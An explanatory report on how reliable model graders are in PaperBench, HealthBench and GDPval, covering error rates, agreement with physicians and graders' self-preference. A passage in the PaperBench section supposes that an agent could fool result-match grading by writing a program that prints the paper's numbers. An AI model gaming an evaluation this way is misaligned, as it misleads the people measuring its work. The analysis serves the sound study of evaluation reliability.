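If people find PaperBench's criteria about as hard to grade as those of Peng and colleagues, even a perfect grader would disagree with many of JudgeEval's labels, and o3-mini would be closer to human accuracy than it appears from its score of 0.83. But Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria before labelling, and most of their criteria don't require understanding a research paper, so experts might agree less often on PaperBench.

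*Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark of research plans, has its own test of graders, called JudgeEval, in which two people marked each of 30 plans. They agreed on 88.4% of the criteria, and a third person decided the rest. Every model tested as a grader made more false passes than false fails. OpenAI's table doesn't show whether o3-mini has the same tendency when it grades code.

### Cheaper grading

Grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers with o3-mini costs about $1,320, or $66 per paper. Running the agent costs extra, about $8,000 for o1. OpenAI offers a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run of reproduce.sh and grades only the code development criteria. This lowers the grading cost to about $10 per paper. Some researchers reduce the cost further. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, used a small subset of Code-Dev with o3-mini as the grader and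 limited two of the agents to one hour.

Code-Dev is a poor substitute for the full benchmark. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48. Code-Dev also consists entirely of the criteria that SimpleJudge grades least accurately.

Papers sometimes compare scores from the two versions. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.7% on Code-Dev for its system with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lead of 53.9 points over an older agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the older agent's scores match its results on the full benchmark, paper by paper. The full benchmark includes execution and result match criteria, which the older agent almost always failed, so part of the lead comes from leaving those criteria out of ReproAgent's score.

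Starace and colleagues also tried pruning the rubrics. Below a chosen depth, they merged each branch of the tree into a single item, which the grader scored between 0 and 1 instead of marking each criterion separately. In the one JudgeEval submission for which they show results, pruning at depth 3 cut the cost of grading to a tenth, and the total score stayed close to the one from full grading.

That is weak evidence for pruned grading. A total can stay the same because errors in different branches cancel out, and they may not cancel out on another submission. Starace and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say they also saw unsatisfactory results.

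Using a newer model as the grader can also save money. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade the full benchmark for about $832, or $42 for each of the 20 papers. However, OpenAI's JudgeEval table doesn't include GPT-5.4, and a newer model's scores don't always match an older one's. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), a benchmark of replications in the social sciences, GPT-4o's and GPT-5's scores for the same items correlated at only 0.40.

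### Weak submissions

SimpleJudge's error rates on JudgeEval can't apply to every submission. If its false-pass and false-fail rates were both 17%, an agent with a true score of 10% would get 8.3 points for criteria it met and 15.3 from false passes, for a measured score of about 24%. An agent that met no criteria would still score 17%, but o3-mini scored only 2.6% when OpenAI tested it as an agent.

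By the error formula, the false-pass rate can't be higher than the measured score, as long as the grader passes met criteria more often than unmet ones. The weighted average false-pass rate on o3-mini's submissions was therefore at most 2.6%. In 14 of the 60 runs, the score was zero to three decimal places, so the grader passed almost nothing.

One reason is that submissions without reproduce.sh automatically get zero on all execution and result match criteria, so the grader can't pass any of these by mistake. But the rule doesn't affect code development criteria, and o3-mini scored only 5.1% on those.

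| Agent | Overall score | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1, unable to stop early | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

The most likely explanation is that weak submissions contain little code to misjudge. Starace and colleagues read some of the agents' logs and found that every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early. o3-mini also had trouble using its tools. A missing function is easier to spot than a subtle mistake in one, and the prompt explicitly treats missing work as a failure. JudgeEval's submissions, some of which started from the original authors' code, probably had more code that was nearly right.

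The table also shows that agents earned almost all their points on code development, so for a typical agent the grader's F1 of 0.72 on those criteria matters more than its overall F1 of 0.83. Its F1 of 0.94 on result match has had little effect on scores because agents rarely produced matching results. Their scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed.

Low scores don't limit the false-fail rate in the same way. If o1 had matched a few results and the grader had missed them all, o1's result match score would still be 0.0%. This is unlikely to have happened often, given the short running times, but we can't tell from them how reliably the grader recognises a successful replication.

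### Strong submissions

Agents have improved since OpenAI validated the grader. Hu and colleagues report 73.7% on Code-Dev, far above o1's 43.4%. On the full benchmark, Chen and colleagues report 33.7% for their best system and 29.5% for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5, though they used a different grader.

Stronger submissions probably contain fewer gaps and more code that looks right but differs from the paper. Hu and colleagues describe such code as a common problem. It runs and may even produce plausible results, but it might use a standard training loop instead of the paper's algorithm, for example, or change a term in the loss function. They cite a 2026 study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych in which even strong models found only 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. SimpleJudge's task is easier because each criterion specifies what to look for, but it can still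 miss such errors.

Graders that only read code can even accept code that doesn't run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a model grader's verdicts on generated code with automatic checks. In one case, more than half of the grader's approvals were for code that could not run. For one model, the estimated chance of at least one success in 128 attempts was 96.4% according to the grader, but 66.5% after the researchers removed approvals of invalid code. This measure exaggerates the effect of false passes because one is enough to count as a success. PaperBench instead averages over hundreds of criteria. Its full version also protects against false passes by running the code, which Code-Dev doesn't do.

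False fails also matter more on strong submissions, because there are more met criteria to reject. If the grader wrongly fails 20% of met criteria and wrongly passes 5% of unmet ones, a measured score of 73.7% would correspond to a true score of 92%. If it wrongly fails 5% and wrongly passes 30%, the true score would be 67%. JudgeEval's published figures aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth. Determining that would require human labels on a sample of criteria from strong submissions, including both passes and fails, with separate error rates for each type of criterion.

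Some evidence suggests that detailed rubrics help in grading good submissions. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) compared two graders that used the same model, one with a rubric for each task and one with the general instructions given to human participants. The rubric grader's rankings were closer to people's and more consistent, although it disagreed with people on several tasks. However, the study tested a different grader from PaperBench's and measured agreement on rankings, which gives little indication of how far off a score is.

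Starace and colleagues acknowledge that SimpleJudge is less accurate than an expert and can give different verdicts on the same submission, but they don't measure how often its verdicts differ. The only repeated grading they show is in the pruning experiment, where they graded one submission three times at each depth. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has a more thorough design that PaperBench users could copy. Two graders each marked the same 52 submissions four times, and the researchers measured how often all four runs agreed on individual criteria and on the overall grade.

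OpenAI also hasn't tested SimpleJudge on submissions designed to fool it, which Starace and colleagues leave to future work. An agent might be able to fool it by writing a program that simply prints the numbers from the paper. For result match criteria, the grader receives reproduce.sh, the log and the new result files, but not the source code. Because the result files would be new, they would pass the timestamp check, and the grader couldn't directly inspect the code that produced them. It might detect the trick when marking code development or execution criteria, for which it does receive the source code, but it marks each criterion separately, so this wouldn't affect the result match grades.

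## Grading health answers in HealthBench and checking the grader against physicians

HealthBench uses rubrics to grade medical advice, which brings two complications that PaperBench doesn't have. Some criteria describe mistakes and carry negative points. Physicians also often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, so OpenAI had no settled verdicts to test its grader against. Instead, it compared how closely the grader agreed with physicians to how closely physicians agreed with each other.

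### How points become a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. They used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. The 3,474 rubrics in their study had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

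According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, 39% of the criteria concern a response's completeness, 33% its accuracy, 16% its awareness of context, 8% its communication quality and 4% whether it follows instructions.

The grader gives no partial credit for a criterion. Negative points count towards the points a response earns but not towards the maximum possible, so the score is

score = points from all met criteria / sum of the positive points

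A response gets 100% if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a hypothetical rubric for a woman with type 2 diabetes who has to start insulin and is afraid of needles. The table shows that rubric applied to an imagined response that ignores her fear and makes up some clinical information.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
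| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor for safety | 7 | Met | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Not met | 0 |
| Recommends asking a healthcare provider about doses | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Met | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | Not met | 0 |

The response earns 8 of 22 possible points, or 36%. Without the made-up information it would have earned 16 points, or 73%.

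A response that met only the two negative criteria would score −10/22, or −45%. HealthBench keeps negative scores for individual conversations and limits only the final average to between 0% and 100%. A harmful response can therefore lower a model's average more than an empty one would.

When OpenAI released HealthBench, its o3 model scored 60% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 graded both models' answers.

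### What the grader has to decide

The grading program makes a separate request for each criterion. The grader receives the conversation, the response and the criterion with its points, and returns a short explanation and a verdict. The response must meet every part of a criterion, but it doesn't have to include every item in a list introduced by words such as "for example". Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, translated the grading prompt for a Japanese adaptation of 79 HealthBench conversations and printed the English version.

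The prompt contains no reference answer or medical sources. This matters little for the criterion about antibiotics, because the grader only has to find a statement in the response. Other criteria require medical knowledge. One of the most common is that the response contains no factual errors, which the grader can judge only from what it learned in training.

Negative criteria also reverse the effect of grading errors. In the insulin example, the score rises from 36% to 73% if the grader overlooks the made-up information, and falls to 27% if it wrongly marks the explanation as overly complex. A grader could also confuse a bad response with an unmet criterion, so the prompt includes an instruction to report only whether the response meets the criterion, not whether the response is good. One example in the prompt is the criterion "Is overly verbose", which a good response should not meet.

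The error formula for pass rates needs a small change to allow for negative points. Let P be the sum of the positive points and N the sum of the negative points without their minus signs. If the grader wrongly marks a share a of met criteria as not met and a share b of unmet criteria as met, a response with a true score s will on average get

measured score = (1 − a − b)s + b(1 − N/P)

If all the criteria are positive, N is 0 and the formula is the same as the one for pass rates. In the insulin rubric, N/P is 10/22, so with a = 5% and b = 15%, a response with a true score of 50% gets about 48%. It would get 55% if all the criteria were positive, but here undeserved penalties offset most of the undeserved credit.

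This offset depends on the grader making errors at the same rates on both kinds of criteria. If a lenient grader gives credit for good content that isn't there and fails to penalize harmful content, both errors will inflate the score.

### OpenAI's check on the consensus criteria

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but OpenAI also wrote 34 consensus criteria that recur across many. One example is whether a response refers an emergency to care with the right urgency. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if a group of physicians agreed it was relevant. According to Inspect Evals, 3,671 conversations have at least one consensus criterion.

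OpenAI checked the grader on these 34 criteria against physicians, who read model responses and marked whether each met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the dataset OpenAI released from this work. It has 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion. The 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, of which 77.0% were "met". Most cases (94.1%) received verdicts from exactly two physicians, and none from more than five.

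GPT-4.1 then graded the same cases and reached a macro F1 of 0.709. The calculation compares the grader with each physician separately, so if two physicians disagree on a case, any verdict from the grader matches one and contradicts the other. The Decoder reported that OpenAI concluded GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

Agnoli and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result on 3,000 randomly drawn cases, using OpenAI's sampling code. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at a macro F1 of 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians with one another.

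However, OpenAI's check covered only the consensus criteria, which are a small part of the benchmark. In the study of AI Overviews, they made up 6,152 of the 41,180 criteria, or 15%. The overviews met 91% of the consensus criteria on accuracy and completeness, but only 43% of the criteria written for a specific question. These question-specific criteria make up most of the rubric and account for most of the points models lose.

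Hisada and colleagues had two physicians per conversation judge responses against the adapted rubrics, most of which contain only criteria specific to that conversation. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria they both judged in identical wording, close to the 77.5% of HealthBench cases on which physicians were unanimous. This suggests that conversation-specific criteria are not much easier for physicians to judge. Their macro F1 of 0.756 was higher than the 0.681 that Agnoli and colleagues found, probably because "met" and "not met" were about equally common in the Japanese data.

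Disagreement on individual criteria can add up to very different scores for a conversation. In the Japanese data, scores calculated from two physicians' verdicts on the same response differed by 23.5 percentage points on average. Much of this difference would cancel out over 5,000 conversations if neither physician were consistently more lenient, but the score of any one conversation is unreliable, even with an expert grader.

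OpenAI's macro F1 of 0.709 applies only to GPT-4.1 as the grader, using OpenAI's method. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini as the default grader, and its version of the check compares the grader with the majority of physicians. When there are only two physicians and they disagree, there is no majority, so the macro F1 from Inspect Evals may not be comparable to OpenAI's.

### Why physicians disagree

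Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. To find out why, Borgohain and Mariathas first fitted a statistical model to the individual verdicts. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for 2.4% of the variance, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

They interpret this remainder as disagreement specific to each case, but it also contains ordinary differences between good and bad responses, because their model has no term for the case itself. A rough calculation separates the two. If two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, 0.1125, which is about 62% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for differences between physicians leaves about 60%. So of the 81.8%, roughly 60 points come from physicians disagreeing about the same response,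 and 22 from differences between responses.

Even so, most disagreement has no obvious source. Borgohain and Mariathas tested several explanations:

- A few unusual physicians: removing the verdicts of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.
- The criterion: it explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method.
- The medical specialty: none of the 300 pairs of specialties differed significantly. Physicians also didn't disagree less within their apparent specialty, but the researchers had to infer that specialty from the cases each physician judged, so this test was weak.
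- The text: a model that used features such as the length of the response predicted disagreement only slightly better than chance, and models based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

Missing information had a clearer effect. A separate group of physicians had recorded whether each of 711 conversations involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind. Some uncertainty was reducible, because the user had left out relevant details or written something ambiguous. In other conversations the only uncertainty was medical, and more detail from the user would not have resolved it.

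| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Medical only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

Physicians apparently agree fairly well on how a response should handle an open medical question. They disagree more when they have to imagine missing details or decide whether the response should have asked for them. A second set of labels supports this, with physicians disagreeing on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough.

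The comparison doesn't prove that the missing information caused the disagreement. Different kinds of conversation can have different consensus criteria, and the analysis doesn't appear to adjust for this. Uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance in disagreement, so clearer conversations would reduce disagreement but leave most of it in place.

Some of the rest may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. No physician in the dataset judged the same case twice, so how much is unknown. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

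They also argue that GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.709 mostly reflects disagreement among physicians, because no grader can match two physicians who disagree. Disagreement does limit the score, but the limit is well above 0.709. Suppose every case had two physicians, and a grader matched all their unanimous verdicts and guessed at random on the rest. With 77.0% of verdicts "met" and 22.5% of cases split, its macro F1 would be about 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.68 when physicians are compared with one another, almost exactly what Agnoli and colleagues measured. GPT-4.1 therefore also contradicts physicians on many cases where they agree.

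### Errors hidden by the agreement figure

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, published counts that show these errors for one consensus criterion, which asks whether the response is free of factually incorrect information. This criterion accounts for 5,105 of the 29,511 cases, and two physicians judged each of them.

| Physicians' verdicts | GPT-4.1: met | GPT-4.1: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
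| Both "met" | 3,175 | 221 | 3,396 |
| One of each | 1,050 | 208 | 1,258 |
| Both "not met" | 246 | 205 | 451 |
| Total | 4,471 | 634 | 5,105 |

The 3,847 cases on which both physicians agreed are the fairest test of the grader. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict as the physicians on 3,380 of them, or 87.9%. A grader that always answered "met" would have matched the physicians on 3,396, or 88.3%.

GPT-4.1 has a much higher macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", than a grader that always answers "met". GPT-4.1 scores 0.93 for "met" and 0.47 for "not met", for an average of 0.70. Always answering "met" scores 0.94 and 0, for an average of 0.47.

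GPT-4.1's grading errors were very uneven, though. It wrongly failed 221 of the 3,396 responses that both physicians considered free of factual errors, or 6.5%. But it passed 246 of the 451 responses in which both physicians saw a factual error, a false-pass rate of 54.5%, even though these were the clearest cases.

With these rates, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.39, so if two models differed by 10 percentage points in how often their responses are free of factual errors, their scores on this criterion would differ by only about 4 points.

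The next table uses the counts from all 5,105 cases to compare GPT-4.1 with each physician individually, as OpenAI's method does. The last column compares the two physicians with each other.

| | GPT-4.1 and a physician | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| Physician's "met" verdicts matched | 91.9% | 84.4% |
| Physician's "not met" verdicts matched | 28.6% | 41.8% |
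| Macro F1 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

GPT-4.1 is about as good as a physician by macro F1, so OpenAI's claim roughly holds for this criterion too. But GPT-4.1 is more lenient: it marked 87.6% of responses as free of errors, while the physicians did so in 78.8% of their verdicts. When one physician found an error, the other physician agreed 41.8% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 28.6% of the time. Similar macro F1 scores can hide this difference, which is important in medicine because missing a false statement is usually worse than objecting to a true one.

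These error rates probably don't apply to the whole benchmark. The grader has to check every statement in a response to apply a criterion that covers any factual error, while most criteria describe the content to look for. GPT-4.1 judged that 93.4% of the 861 AI Overviews with this general criterion met it. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and GPT-4.1 found at least one such claim in 22.2% of the overviews, and in 28% of those that had passed the general criterion. Some of these claims may be harmful without being false, and some of GPT-4.1's verdicts may be wrong. Still, the result suggests that the grader finds errors more easily when the criterion describes them.

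A published HealthBench score doesn't show how many of its points depend on the general criterion. That criterion appeared in about a quarter of the rubrics for the AI Overviews, usually alongside many other criteria, so its effect on the total score is limited. But a high pass rate on it is weak evidence that a model's medical statements are true.

### Better comparisons with physicians

Agreement between two physicians is a low standard for a grader, because each physician is compared with only one other person, who may also be wrong. A panel can provide more reliable labels, but the comparison will favour the grader unless physicians and graders are both scored against those labels.

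In the Japanese study, for example, a group that included physicians settled the disagreements between the two original physicians and produced final labels for 997 criteria. The study tested nine grader configurations, which had macro F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.85 against these labels. Hisada and colleagues point out that all nine exceeded the macro F1 of 0.756 between the two physicians. But the two physicians' verdicts scored 0.86 and 0.90 against the final labels, higher than every grader. That comparison is biased the other way, in the physicians' favor, because the final labels are partly based on their verdicts. The physicians' true accuracy relative to the graders is somewhere between these two results.

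*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids both problems for physicians. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics judged responses to 159 questions without seeing the grader's verdicts or each other's. The researchers then tested each physician against the other two. If those two agreed, their verdict was the reference, and if they disagreed, a fourth physician decided. This kept each physician's verdict from influencing the reference used to test that physician. The researchers also required that the grader's macro F1 reach at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or that its 95% confidence interval include their average.

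A check of the grader should also include responses from several models, because physicians agree with each other more on some models' responses than on others'. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians independently judged responses from 11 models. The macro F1 between the two groups ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, 28.6% of cases had a macro F1 below 0.6, compared with 5.3% to 6.5% for the three models with the highest agreement. A grader that matches physicians on average could therefore be much less reliable for one model in a ranking.

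### Whether agreement shows that a verdict is correct

All of these checks use physicians' verdicts as the ground truth. Kaul and Khurshid object that agreement with physicians doesn't establish that a verdict is medically correct, and they use the 5,105 cases to show how little can be concluded from the data.

GPT-4.1 and both physicians gave the same verdict in 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. If all of these shared verdicts are correct and GPT-4.1 is wrong in every other case, its accuracy is 66.2% and the physicians' is nearly 88%. If GPT-4.1 is instead right in every other case, its accuracy is 100% and the physicians' is 78.5%. The agreement figures fit both possibilities, so GPT-4.1 could be much less accurate than the physicians or much more accurate.

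Neither extreme is likely, because GPT-4.1 would have to be either always wrong or always right in the 1,258 cases where the physicians disagreed and the 467 where it contradicted both of them. Still, the data are not enough to determine the grader's accuracy. The uncertainty is even larger because the 3,380 unanimous verdicts could include shared mistakes. Physicians and language models learn from many of the same guidelines and publications, so an outdated recommendation could mislead both physicians and the grader.

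Physicians may also judge differently when they grade than when they treat patients. Kaul and Khurshid examined the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, which cover 525 conversations started by medical professionals. Of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions, they traced about 86% to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies estimate that actual care follows guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of that gap comes from outdated knowledge or mistakes, but some comes from good reasons to treat a particular patient differently. If rubrics mostly repeat guidelines, they may penalize a response that makes a justified exception.

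Physicians' answers also score poorly on HealthBench. Inspect Evals lists a score of 13% for physicians who wrote responses without AI, and 48% for those who could use responses from OpenAI's April 2025 models, which scored 49% on their own. OpenAI warned that physicians don't normally write chat-style answers, so the 13% is weak evidence of their medical knowledge. But it shows that rubrics written by physicians can require far more than physicians would write themselves.

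Kaul and Khurshid would prefer to test medical AI against real treatment outcomes, especially the results of randomized trials. A model could then get credit for being right when the consensus is wrong, which isn't possible with a benchmark based on physicians' opinions. Outcomes would be a better standard for questions about which treatment works.

For most of HealthBench, however, physician agreement is probably the best standard available. Trials can't determine whether a response explained a risk clearly, asked for a missing detail or suited the user's level of knowledge. Kaul and Khurshid themselves accept people as the final judges of qualities such as empathy. Even for treatments, trials usually measure average effects, and their participants may differ from the person asking. Many criteria also require little medical judgment from the grader. For example, a grader only has to read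 a response to check whether it states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and two careful readers who agree are very likely to be right.

Physician-written criteria also make practical sense because a health system that uses a model will expect its advice to follow accepted standards of care, which physicians know. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading responses against such criteria is a very good way to evaluate them. Kaul and Khurshid counter that medical evidence is full of uncertainty and controversy, and that AI should help resolve it instead of repeating the current consensus. That is a reasonable goal for medical research, but a benchmark can still be useful if it only tests whether a model gives the advice most physicians would want patients to receive.

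The objection is therefore strongest for criteria such as the one about factual errors, where the grader and the physicians all have to decide what is medically true. Physicians could check disputed cases under these criteria against the medical literature. Resolving the 467 cases in which GPT-4.1 contradicted both physicians would narrow the possible range of its accuracy from 34 percentage points to 25, still assuming that the unanimous verdicts are right. The remaining 25 points come from the cases on which the physicians disagreed.

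Agreement on a verdict also doesn't show that the criterion deserves its points. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found several kinds of faults in the original rubrics:

- Wrong signs: in a conversation about severe chest pain, a response lost 8 points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line.
- Contradictions: in a conversation about an antidepressant, suggesting a skipped or split dose could earn 7 points under one criterion and lose 10 under another.
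- Double counting: a response about leg cramps that left out a warning about blood clots missed 10 points and also lost 10.
- Unfinished text: one criterion ended in the middle of a sentence, after "Uses heavily technical terms like."

A grader that follows its instructions will apply these criteria as written and will agree with two physicians who do the same. The general criterion about factual errors appeared in eight of the 79 conversations, and one of the Japanese reviewers thought it was impossible to judge.

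The reviewers flagged 67 of about 1,020 criteria in their final round. Roughly a third of these problems, or about 2% of the criteria, came from the original benchmark. The 2% isn't an estimate for HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers didn't choose the conversations at random and an earlier round of editing had already corrected some of the faults.

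## Testing whether a grader favours its own developer's models

OpenAI uses its own models to grade answers from both its own and competitors' models. If a grader is more lenient with OpenAI's answers than with Anthropic's or Google's, its error rates differ between models, and a score gap may not show which model is better.

A grader shows self-preference if it favours outputs from its own model or model family over other models' outputs more than people do. Giving its own model the top score does not by itself show self-preference, because that score may be right. A grader that scores every model more generously than people do is lenient, which is a different problem.

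### Where the finding comes from

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is the usual source on whether models favour their own output. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles, and each model compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. The researchers had no human ratings of quality for these comparisons, but they could check pairs of graders against each other. For example, if GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 should give its own a 30% chance. For each pair of models, the two figures added up to more than 100%, so at least one of the two graders was favouring itself.

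GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing, the models' self-preference rose as their recognition improved. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own when the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each one. The researchers take these results as evidence, but not proof, that recognition contributes to self-preference.

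Later studies used tasks with checkable answers, which show whether a grader's preference for its own output is deserved. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that undeserved self-preference persists particularly on items the grader gets wrong, and recommended larger, more capable graders as one remedy.

Graders may also make errors on those items because the problems are too hard for them. A model that can't solve a problem is probably also bad at comparing solutions to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They counted only the extra preference for the grader's own answer as self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, 51% of the earlier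 findings remained statistically significant. On average, the graders' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods.

The results for one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, on a set of general requests called AlpacaEval show why the control matters.

| Size of grader (billions of parameters) | Average probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
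|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest graders performed close to chance. Larger ones chose their own inferior answers less often, but a larger share of these remaining errors was specific to their own answers. This result covers only one model family and one dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that a stronger grader is more neutral.

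### Self-preference with rubrics

In all of these experiments, the grader chose between two texts. In PaperBench and HealthBench, it instead judges whether one response meets one criterion, without seeing a competing answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that grading against criteria reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it.

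In one study, 12 models graded their own and one another's responses. Each grader's ratio was its false-pass rate on its own responses divided by its average false-pass rate on responses from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as using no commas, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

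The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the grader had to judge whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had a ratio of 6. GPT-5 was right on 97% of its verdicts, so these errors were rare, but they were heavily concentrated on its own code. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty for graders, GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained its failures, so failures that were harder to spot than those of weaker models don't fully explain it. A likely reason is that the misunderstanding that causes a bug also keeps the same model from noticing it, which can happen even if the model doesn't recognise the code as its own.

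On HealthBench, the researchers had no program to supply the correct verdicts, so they used the majority vote of a panel of five models from different families. The table shows how far some graders' scores for each model differed from the panel's, in points out of 100, after subtracting each grader's average leniency.

| Grader | GPT-5's score | gpt-oss-120b's score | Claude Sonnet 4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
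| GPT-5 | +4.6 | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −5.2 | +0.3 |

As a grader, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Claude's by 2.0, so its lead over Claude grew by 2.6 points. It didn't favour gpt-oss-120b, the other OpenAI model, and gpt-oss-120b favoured neither itself nor GPT-5.

Some of the 4.6 points may be deserved, because the panel may have underrated GPT-5. Gemma 3 27B, one of the panel's five models, marked GPT-5 far lower than the panel as a whole did, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked it higher. Pombal and colleagues expect the opposite error, because a panel that includes every model family should share some of the graders' preferences and so understate them. Settling this would require physicians' verdicts on the same responses. The study also didn't test GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original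 grader.

Self-preference was stronger on criteria with negative points and on themes such as communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about following instructions.

### What OpenAI reported about GDPval

OpenAI reported a possible sign of self-preference in GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. For the headline results, experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work from models and human professionals, and each comparison took over an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts per model at each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts judge each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the human's or better.

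The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so experts may have guessed where some of the work came from.

OpenAI's experimental grader for GDPval is based on GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. It receives the request, the reference files, the two pieces of work and a rubric that experts wrote and reviewed. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to help refine the rubrics. The grader doesn't cover 12 of the 220 tasks. Some of these need internet access, and three are software tasks in languages other than Python. The grader also has trouble with certain fonts and with sounds other than speech.

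To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. With H for the expert's score and A for the grader's,

agreement = mean of 1 − |H − A|

If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader calls a tie, the agreement for that comparison is 1 − |1 − 0.5| = 0.5. If the grader instead prefers the human's work, the agreement is 0. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would get at least 50%.

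The grader agreed less with experts on work from capable OpenAI models. OpenAI wrote that this fits the evidence that models often favour their own responses, and cited Panickssery and colleagues.

The result fits, but it is weak evidence by itself because the formula ignores whether disagreements favour the model or the human. Suppose a grader and an expert disagree on 35 of 100 comparisons, with no ties. If the grader prefers the model's output in 25 of the 35 and the human's in 10, it raises the model's win rate by 15 points. If those numbers are swapped, it lowers the win rate by 15 points, but agreement is 65% in both cases.

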